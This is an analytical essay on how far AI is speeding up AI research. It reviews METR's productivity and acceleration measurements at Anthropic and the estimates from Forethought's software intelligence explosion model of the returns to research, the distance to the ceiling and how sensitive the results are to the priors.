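It has become difficult to measure even whether AI helps programmers finish tasks sooner. In an early 2025 experiment, METR (2026) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because developers avoided the experiment, or kept certain tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help a lot.

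People's own estimates of the speedup are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures can be right if people spend some of the time they save on work that wasn't worth doing without AI. Self-reports are also unreliable, since the developers whom AI slowed down in early 2025 believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

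METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analyzed transcripts of 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR technical staff. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but they cover only tasks for which staff had chosen to use AI.

Anthropic's figures are higher still. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's code output per developer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times what it was before coding agents. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March, 130 employees estimated how much its Mythos Preview model increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower.

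Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how producing eight times as much code would affect overall research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb–Douglas formula implies that they become 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly changes if coding and the rest of research are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their coding time to other work, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time saved would still make them 2.75 times as productive. The elasticity can't be zero, because the amount of code could then have at most doubled, rather than grown eightfold.

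Kwa's elasticity is between two kinds of labour, so it doesn't measure whether researchers run short of chips. The code may also be less valuable than it used to be. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code to do the same job, which is a rough estimate from METR's earlier experiment, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central guess is around 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

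When a company's researchers become more productive, its AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives Ryan Greenblatt's method for converting a labour speed-up into a progress speed-up. He measures the labour speed-up as how much faster all employees would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. He takes the pace of algorithmic progress to be proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power for experiments. With compute unchanged, a fourfold labour speed-up makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

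He is unsure about the exponents. If the exponent for labour is 0.3 instead of 0.55, the same fourfold speed-up raises overall progress by only a third, and if it is 0.7, overall progress slightly more than doubles. In his central version, labour must work 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, it must work about eight times as fast. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40-fold if that gain was the fourfold one from its survey. Greenblatt strongly doubted that figure. He also doubted that employees were four times as productive, and guessed 1.55 times.

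METR has since tried to avoid the problem of developers who won't work without AI. On 30 November, it described a pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and was randomly assigned one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Because METR sets the task, nobody can reserve AI for the work it does best. The design can show how much one generation of AI improves on another, but not the total gain over working unaided. The task also has a clear measure of success, so it tests little of the judgment needed to decide what to research. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview found gains mainly in engineering, with smaller gains in research judgment, and ASARA would have to supply both.

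### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids having to convert productivity into progress, because it starts with how fast the models improved. METR staff spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

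The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Before October 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year. Since then it has risen by about 29 points a year, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR therefore estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other ways of doing the analysis widens the range to 1.1 to 2.9.

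METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes models from all developers, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent improvement look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The index also consists mostly of well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can check. In earlier work, METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Progress on such tasks could therefore be faster than progress on the parts of research that are harder to specify or check.

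METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. In the interviews, one researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two to code and run, so he tried fewer of them. Others now give agents as many as ten ideas at a time to implement and test. These accounts make it plausible that AI contributed a lot, but they also suggest that researchers now want to run many more experiments, which need chips.

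Readers can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which METR quotes the company as saying were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The trend in benchmark scores is public, but 新智元 reports that the estimates of algorithmic progress and the main data on research inputs are not, and that readers can see only part of the evidence for AI's contribution. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the evidence for that is also missing.

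The missing material includes the evidence that matters most for the elasticity. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders therefore have to trust the conclusion of the people best placed to know whether chips are holding researchers back.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*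 (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The 80% figure has drawn the most specific criticism. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Using Greenblatt's formula and allowing for this extra compute, he finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

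For example, if research labour and experimental compute both double, software progress becomes twice as fast. If only labour doubles, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, which is less than half of the gain. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because companies also use large amounts of compute for experiments that don't produce a finished model.

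Forethought assumes a fixed stock of chips in its speed-up, so only the gain from labour alone, 1.46 in this case, is evidence about it. This holds even if AI deserves credit for Anthropic's extra compute, which is a reasonable view because the company might not have bought the compute without AI to use it.

### What partial automation implies for full automation

The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI has sped up overall progress 1.7-fold. If software supplied half of earlier progress, and growing compute contributes as much as before, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. With Greenblatt's two-thirds share for software, the figure is about 2. Forethought's range for *full* automation starts at 2, so the speed-up from AI that still needs human researchers may already be above the low end of that range.

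Excluding values below 2.4 changes the prior only slightly, because just 7% of the probability in the log-uniform distribution lies there. The median rises from 8 to 8.8. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, even this increase is too large.

Measurements at today's level of automation also can't do much to settle the argument over chips. If AI has made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, then in the earlier table, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 increases the speed-up only from 1.6 to 2.0. For ASARA, the same change increases it from 2 to 15. To tell the two elasticities apart now, METR would have to know the gains in both software progress and researchers' productivity to within about 25%. Its range for the overall acceleration, from 1.3 to 3, is far too wide.

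The evidence counts against very strong bottlenecks. If researchers had to become 40 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress, as Anthropic's spring estimate seemed to imply, AI should not have produced an acceleration anywhere near METR's figure within months. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Either researchers gained more from AI than he thought, or each gain in labour sped up progress more than he thought, or much of the speed-up came from extra chips.

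Forethought's middle estimate is reasonably close to what METR's figures imply. In one variant of Forethought's model, AI's help builds up gradually over five years instead of starting with ASARA. At the median, software progress begins 10% above its usual pace and rises in a straight line to 8 times that pace. If the build-up had started when the paper appeared, software would be improving at almost three times the usual pace by November 2026. METR's figures imply a slightly smaller speed-up, measured against a later and probably faster baseline.

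If automation is gradual, the arrival of ASARA is less abrupt, because a company would experience full automation as one more in a series of accelerations. If earlier systems have already raised the pace of research to six times the 2020–2024 level, a speed-up of 8 means that ASARA adds only another third. Those systems would also have made some of the easier discoveries, so a fast initial pace would be harder to sustain.

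The difference in baselines can cause a larger error. Forethought's figure of 8 is a multiple of the pace in 2020–2024, while METR compares Anthropic's progress with a period that began in March 2024, when the trend in benchmark scores was already steepening. Suppose software improved 1.5 times as fast in METR's baseline period as in Forethought's. A pace 2.4 times METR's baseline would then be 3.6 times Forethought's, and would have to increase only 2.2-fold more to reach 8. A forecaster who applied the 8 to today's pace would predict progress at 29 times the 2020–2024 pace, close to the top of Forethought's range.

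## Whether progress would keep accelerating, and where it would stop

How long progress keeps accelerating after full automation depends mainly on the returns to software research, r, and on how far away the ceiling is.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the effect of r with an imaginary company that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, so the company's chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half, each doubling takes less time than the last, and software would in theory become infinitely efficient after eight months. If the number triples each time instead, from two to six to eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and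 4.5 months, and progress slows.

If the work needed grows 1.5-fold with each doubling of efficiency, it grows by 0.58 doublings, so r is 1/0.58, or 1.7. If the work triples instead, it grows by 1.58 doublings, so r is 1/1.58, or 0.63.

### Estimating r from human research

Forecasters can estimate r before AI takes over research, because human researchers face diminishing returns too. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

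Forethought relies most on Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition model to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. By the simple ratio, an r of 1.4 means the number of researchers doubled every 12 or 13 months.

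Eth and Davidson collect estimates for other fields, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds newer ones for image recognition and language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (2024) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition (2025) | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models (2025) | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
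| Reinforcement learning (data needed, not computing power) | 1.6 | |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 | |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 | |

Most of these figures are above 1, but the highest come from the fields least like modern AI. The figure for algorithms in general is especially rough. It comes from comparing a 28% annual improvement in the median class of algorithm with annual growth of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

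The estimate of r also depends on whose research effort is counted. Training efficiency for language models rose about 2.7-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, while OpenAI's staff has recently grown about 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives an r of about 1.2. If we instead counted the effort of a wider field growing only 1.6-fold a year, r would be about 2.1.

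### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five adjustments

These estimates describe people improving one kind of efficiency while their supply of chips grew. Forethought needs r for AI researchers improving every aspect of software with a fixed supply of chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore starts at 1.4 and makes five adjustments. For each adjustment, the third column of the table shows what the final r would be without it if the others still changed r by the same proportions.

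| Adjustment | r afterwards | Final r without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 | | Data, with a wide interval |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 0.6 | Some data, weighed by judgment |
| Methods applied after the main training run help too | 4 | 0.8 | Mostly judgment |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | 1.6 | Judgment |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 | 2.1 | Two measured growth rates |
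| Returns get worse before ASARA arrives | 1.2 | 1.7 | Extrapolation from a guessed ceiling |

Without either of the upward adjustments, r would end below 1 and the median run would slow down from the start.

The adjustment for capability is the largest. A company that becomes twice as efficient at training can use the same chips to train a better model, which may be worth more than having twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the better model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and choose 2. Using 1.7 would have given a final r of 1.0, and using 2.5 would have given 1.5.

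Davidson later checked this choice against other evidence. His median inputs imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes AI researchers four times as productive. AI 2027's survey of researchers, combined with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how effective compute translates into ability, implies only a 2.2-fold gain. Davidson acknowledged that he may have given capability too much weight, though he thought 2.2 might be too low. In his model, a 2.2-fold gain is equivalent to only 1.1 doublings of copies, which would lower the final r to about 0.7.

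But all of this evidence comes from within the human range. The first AI to surpass every human researcher might easily make many discoveries that nobody could have made before, so gains in capability could add more to research above the human level than below it.

The next adjustment to r accounts for fine-tuning, prompting and the software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that each year such methods improve models as much as tripling the training compute would. Better training algorithms contribute about as much, so including these methods would justify doubling r. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by only 1.45, because these methods may soon run out of ways to improve any one underlying model.

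Davidson and Houlden then lower r from 4 to 3 because the company can no longer buy more chips for experiments. The size of this reduction is a judgment call. Their equations give labour and computing power equal weight, so if the number of experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of past progress would have come from the extra experiments, and r should fall to 2. If the number of experiments had not grown at all, r should stay at 4. The right value depends on whether small experiments, which have become far more plentiful, matter as much as full-scale ones, which have not. Davidson and Houlden chose the midpoint. Using 2 instead of 3 would make the final r 0.8, and using 4 would make it 1.6.

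Past progress may also overstate how quickly efficiency would improve with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers have repeatedly gained access to much more hardware, and may have made easy discoveries each time because some techniques only work at the new scale. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden use an OpenAI study of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, rather than every nine as in Epoch AI's analysis, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. The hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time, so efficiency at a constant scale might have improved slightly faster than OpenAI measured.

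The last adjustment allows for the discoveries that people and weaker AI will make before ASARA exists. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 OOMs from its ceiling, that r falls evenly to zero as software approaches it, and that research will cover 3 of those OOMs by 2030. This cuts r by 30%. But their median estimate puts the ceiling 11 OOMs beyond ASARA, which would be 14 OOMs away at the start. With that ceiling, r would fall only to about 1.3. If ASARA instead arrived after only one more OOM of progress, r would still be about 1.5.

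The upward adjustments multiply r by almost three and the downward ones divide it by slightly more, so it ends up close to where it started. Starting from the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval would give a final r of 0.7 or 2.1. To allow for errors in the adjustments, Davidson and Houlden widen their range to run from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6. The median is slightly above the threshold, which makes acceleration slightly more likely than not, but a modest change to almost any step would make it slightly less likely than not.

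### Estimates since Forethought's

The shortage of chips slows progress more in Ho and Whitfill's calculation than in Davidson and Houlden's. Ho and Whitfill estimate that efficiency at AI companies grows about threefold a year, computing power 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and its one-third weight reduces r by a factor of three, to about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter in Forethought's calculation, and a threefold reduction there would leave a final r of about 0.5. Ho and Whitfill don't regard the matter as settled, and propose experiments such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to see how much their progress depends on computing power.

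Forethought's model also treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the field's leading figures. He models progress in efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does per unit of computing power on the research tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

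Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are above 1 for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. The company gains no research labour from improving capability alone, because it has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

Tadepalli bases his estimate of the returns for efficiency on the computing power a model needs to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. That requirement has been falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year. He combines this rate with three estimates of training efficiency and divides the result by the growth of staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

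For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of the growth to software. From the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. His resulting estimate of the returns for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

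Returns are above 1 for efficiency in 56% of Tadepalli's simulated runs, for capability in 85%, and for both in 49%. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because his input ranges cover only the published evidence. His study and Forethought's, which gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1, support each other less than their similar figures suggest. Forethought's model starts at full automation, which Tadepalli's never reaches. Tadepalli's also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which Ho and Whitfill think would keep r below 1.

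Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than learning all his other inputs combined. Published estimates also disagree more about this rate than about any other input. Dividing the estimate from each of his four sources by the same growth in staff gives r values of 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1.

The estimate of 0.1 comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale, and the remaining factor of 2.6 was independent of scale.

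An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic, however, for a company with a large, fixed stock of chips. If its AI researchers discovered another technique that works best at large scale, the company would get the full benefit at once, because it already operates at that scale. How much this helps depends on how often researchers find such techniques, and the past gains come from too few of them to estimate that rate reliably. Progress could also be harder to continue if it has come largely from better data, as Epoch AI suggests it may have. Human researchers could draw on the internet, whereas AI researchers would have to create most of their data. Davidson calls the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion.

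### How far away the ceiling is

AI capability on a fixed set of chips must have a limit, because the chips can run only a finite number of different programs. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above the human level, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth able to do science, not the most intelligent one possible.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance by comparing ASARA's training with human learning. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning take about 10^24 operations. They assume training ASARA takes 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest company to manage by the end of the decade. A person would then learn 10,000 times, or 4 OOMs, more efficiently than ASARA. Because both numbers are uncertain, they use a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

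Human learning is not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which AI could improve on it.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data: brains see very little for their size | 10–100,000× | 1–5 |
| Relevant data: experts spend only part of their lives studying their field | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Better data, such as clearer explanations and superhuman demonstrations | 3–300× | 0.5–2.5 |
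| Freedom from physical constraints on the brain, such as slow signals | 3–100× | 0.5–2 |
| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30× | 0.5–1.5 |
| Copies that share their thoughts directly instead of through language | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Total | | 4–14 |

The range for the amount of data is by far the widest. A brain has about 10^14 connections and, if it processes one piece of data a second, takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces in thirty years. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable connection. If the same rule applied to brains, a brain would need about two million times as much data as it gets in those thirty years, and a smaller model trained for longer could match it with 4 or 5 OOMs less computation. But the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

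The paper originally gave the total as 4 to 12 OOMs. A reader added up the upper bounds and got 14, and Davidson corrected the sum. He and Houlden kept their upper limit of 10 because they thought the high end was extreme and suspected that some of the gains overlapped. The correction doubled their judgment-based reduction from 2 OOMs to 4. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning to their range of 4 to 10 gives a final range of 6 to 16 OOMs, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace.

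The result also depends on adding up all the lowest values and then all the highest. If the seven gains and the gap to human learning were independent, with every value (in OOMs) within each range equally likely, the median distance from ASARA to the ceiling would be 13 OOMs, and the probability that it exceeds 10 OOMs would be about 95%. Forethought's prior has a median of 11 OOMs and puts that probability at 60%. Overlap between the gains would lower the 13 OOMs and the 95%, but nobody has estimated its size.

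One critic also raised a more basic objection to the ranges, asking why fundamentally better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or three million times. Known physical limits, such as the minimum energy that a computation requires, barely constrain the answer. The critic worried that readers would see precise inputs in a simulation and assume that evidence supported all of them.

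Davidson largely accepted the point about this input. He said the category covered all other possible improvements and called it "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise how AI might surpass the brain and how large the gains would be, and had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than in the simulation, and that it would be fair to give more probability to really dramatic explosions. But he maintained that the paper contained some evidence about the ceiling, because the comparison with human learning could have shown a much smaller gap, and the experts could have failed to think of any large improvement on the brain.

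Historical data provide only limited evidence about where progress would stop. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. Davidson and Houlden took this as a reason to doubt that the ceiling is distant. However, the finding concerns the computing power needed to reproduce an old level of ability, which must eventually stop falling because no one will train a capable model with almost no computation. The ceiling concerns how good a model a company can train with the computing power it already has, which could improve for much longer. Davidson accepted that this difference weakens the historical argument, and knew of no data on how much models improve when computing power is held fixed.

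### How returns would decline on the way there

Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. This assumption has a large effect on the forecast. It is the simplest choice, but the evidence does not favour it over others.

The table uses Forethought's median inputs (an initial r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 years of progress away at the 2020–2024 rate) and varies only how r declines.

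| How r declines | Progress in the first year (at the 2020–2024 pace) |
|---|---|
| Drops to 0.6 after one year's worth of progress, then stays there | 2.6 years |
| Falls evenly all the way to the ceiling (Forethought) | 4.4 years |
| Stays at 1.2 halfway to the ceiling, then falls evenly | about 9 years |
| Stays at 1.2 until just before the ceiling | 11 years, reached in 10.5 months |

If returns drop early, the median run no longer fits three years of progress into one. If they hold up until the end, the same run fits in more than ten, even though it starts no faster and has the same ceiling. The timing matters this much because r starts only slightly above 1, so even a gradual decline soon takes it below 1.

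The decline may come early. Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish more steeply in most technologies than they have in AI software, so AI software may come to resemble them as it matures. Davidson also thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below 1 at some point during 10 orders of magnitude of progress, especially if the number of researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays nearly the same.

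Computer hardware is the best example on the other side. Eth and Davidson estimate that r was about 7 over the history of hardware and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. If those figures are roughly right, r stayed far above 1 through decades of enormous improvement. They may be too high, because some of the gains counted as returns to research came from larger factories and more experienced workers. Hardware companies also expanded their factories and experiments throughout, while Forethought's hypothetical company has a fixed supply of chips.

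### The time each round takes

Software could also stop accelerating well below its ceiling because each round of AI producing better AI takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time. In Forethought's equations, every improvement feeds back instantly. Ord proves that if improvement comes in separate rounds, software can't become infinitely good within a finite time unless the rounds keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. For example, if every round takes at least a week, a company can complete at most 52 in a year, no matter how much each one adds.

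Ord gives an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and researchers who run on the faster computers take one year to double it again, then six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, however, speed would double only five times in those four years, and every three months after that. Progress would then be fast, but it would accelerate again only if each round brought a larger gain than the last, which Ord's argument allows.

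Davidson and Houlden test a version of their model in which training runs must become twice as fast each time the pace of progress doubles, and part of each software improvement goes towards speeding up training. This changes their headline probabilities by at most about two percentage points. In the model's median run, the pace never rises more than about a third above its starting level, so training hardly needs to get faster. But Ord considers a minimum training time the more likely obstacle, and this version doesn't include one.

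A minimum time for training and deploying a new model would matter most in the fastest runs. If it were one month, and software improved only through new models, there could be at most twelve models in a year. Three years of progress at the 2020–2024 rate takes 24 doublings, so each model would have to bring an average of two. Ten years takes 80 doublings, so each would have to bring nearly seven, making software about a hundred times as good every month.

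## How much the answers depend on the priors

Forethought's two headline probabilities, 60% and 20%, follow so closely from its priors that a few multiplications roughly reproduce both. One reader of the paper worked out a short argument for each number, and Davidson agreed with the reasoning. A forecaster who rejects either number can use these arguments to identify what they disagree with.

### The headline numbers by hand

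The chance of fitting three years of progress into one can be estimated crudely by assuming a constant pace. The initial speed-up must then be at least 6, which has a 60% chance. Some runs accelerate and others slow down, but these roughly offset each other.

Ten years in one requires two other things. Progress must accelerate, so r has to start above 1, and the ceiling must be more than ten years of progress away:

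P(r above 1) = ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = 58%

P(ceiling above 10 years) = (16 − 10) / (16 − 6) = 60%

Multiplying them gives 35%. The initial speed-up matters much less here, because a run that accelerates for long enough makes up for a slow start.

The reader checked this argument by changing the inputs in the online version of the model. Without a ceiling, about 60% of runs fit ten years of progress into one year, which is roughly the chance that r starts above 1. Setting r to 3.6 in every run also gives about 60%, because then only the ceiling can stop a run. If r keeps its starting value until software hits the ceiling, the result is 33%, close to the 35% from multiplication.

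The published figure is 18% because r starts falling at the first doubling. If r starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is eleven years away, r drops below 1 a third of the way to the ceiling, after less than four years' worth of progress. So r has to start some way above 1, and the ceiling has to be some way beyond ten years. The reader suggested requiring r to start above 1.5, which has a 40% chance, and the ceiling to be at least eleven years away, which has a 50% chance, giving 20% together.

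### Changing one prior at a time

The table below shows how both numbers change when one prior changes and the others stay the same. The figures come from a simplified version of the model that fixes p at its median. This version also fixes the ceiling for the three-year column and the initial speed-up for the ten-year column, except in rows that change them. With Forethought's priors, it gives the same 57% and 18% as the full simulation, but the other figures could be off by a few percentage points.

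| Priors | At least 3 years in one (2020–2024 pace) | At least 10 years in one (2020–2024 pace) |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's | 57% | 18% |
| Initial speed-up from 1 to 16, instead of 2 to 32 | 49% | 15% |
| Initial speed-up from 4 to 64 | 66% | 20% |
| r from 0.4 to 1.8, instead of 0.4 to 3.6 | 38% | 3% |
| Ceiling from 6 to 22 years away, instead of 6 to 16 | 59% | 28% |
| No ceiling | 65% | 59% |

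Halving the top of the range for r lowers the chance of very fast progress the most. It cuts the chance that r starts above 1 from 58% to 39%, and it removes nearly all the runs that accelerate for long enough to make ten years of progress. A forecaster could easily choose this lower limit, since she would only have to think that r can't exceed 1.8 once the supply of chips stops growing. Some estimates that allow for a chip shortage are far below 1.8.

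Halving every initial speed-up lowers the probability of fitting three years of progress into one by only eight percentage points. The shortcut that assumes a constant pace predicts a fall from 60% to 35%. The simulated fall is smaller because the simulation counts the fastest year in each run rather than the first, so runs that start slowly and then accelerate can still reach three years.

The rows for the initial speed-up also give a rough idea of what more chips would do. Another reader objected that companies would keep buying chips during the explosion, and that ten times as many chips should make progress several times as fast, not just add half a year of progress to each year. Davidson agreed and suggested doubling the initial speed-up to approximate doubling compute. He thought extra chips would mostly bring the same progress sooner. Ten years of progress might take six months instead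 of twelve, but diminishing returns could still keep the twelve-month total to about eleven years.

After a reader questioned the original limit, Davidson reran the full simulation with the most distant ceiling six orders of magnitude further away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years in one barely changed. The chance of fifteen years of progress in four months rose from near zero to about 10%.

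Without a ceiling, every run in which r starts above 1 eventually makes unlimited progress, however slowly it begins. The 59% in the last row therefore consists of the 58% of runs in which r starts above 1, plus a few that begin fast enough to finish before they slow down.

Forecasters still disagree about the measurements behind r, the most influential input. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether growing compute has inflated these measurements, because some techniques help more in larger training runs. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

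On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 0.76 times the larger one, so using the smaller gain would multiply r by 0.76. Davidson expects the real effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much.

A small correction could raise Forethought's forecast, because *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* already multiplies r by 9/16, or 0.56, to allow for a fixed scale of hardware. Replacing 0.56 with 0.76 would raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.6, and the simplified model would then give about a 71% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 26% chance of ten. But the 0.56 corrects image-recognition data that span a decade of growing compute, so a correction suited to comparisons a few months apart may be too mild for those data.

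### The shape of a prior

Two forecasters can agree on the lowest and highest plausible values of r and still get very different answers. If r is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 3.6, instead of log-uniformly, the chance that it starts above 1 rises from 58% to 81%. The simplified model then gives an 80% chance of fitting three years of progress into one year and a 32% chance of fitting ten. The uniform distribution is hard to defend because its median is 2.0, while the evidence Forethought collected points to about 1.2. But a reader who saw only the two bounds couldn't tell which distribution the forecaster had used.

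The shape of the distribution matters much less when the median stays the same. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) has no sharp cutoffs. With a median r of 1.2, a 5% chance of values below 0.4 and a 5% chance of values above 3.6, it gives 59% and 16% for the two probabilities. The extra chance of very high returns barely raises the ten-year probability, because runs with r at 3.6 already reach ten years of progress whenever the ceiling allows it.

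The ceiling prior is different because its upper bound alone determines some results. For example, Forethought's claim that thirty years of progress won't fit into one follows from its assumption that the ceiling is at most 16 years of progress away.

If a forecaster instead gives a 20% chance that the ceiling is 40 years of progress away, and spreads the other 80% between 6 and 16 years as before, her chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to about 24%. Thirty years in one also becomes possible. With the ceiling 40 years away and the other inputs at their medians, that would require r to start at about 1.8 or higher. r has a 32% chance of starting that high, so her chance of thirty years in one is about 6% (20% × 32%).

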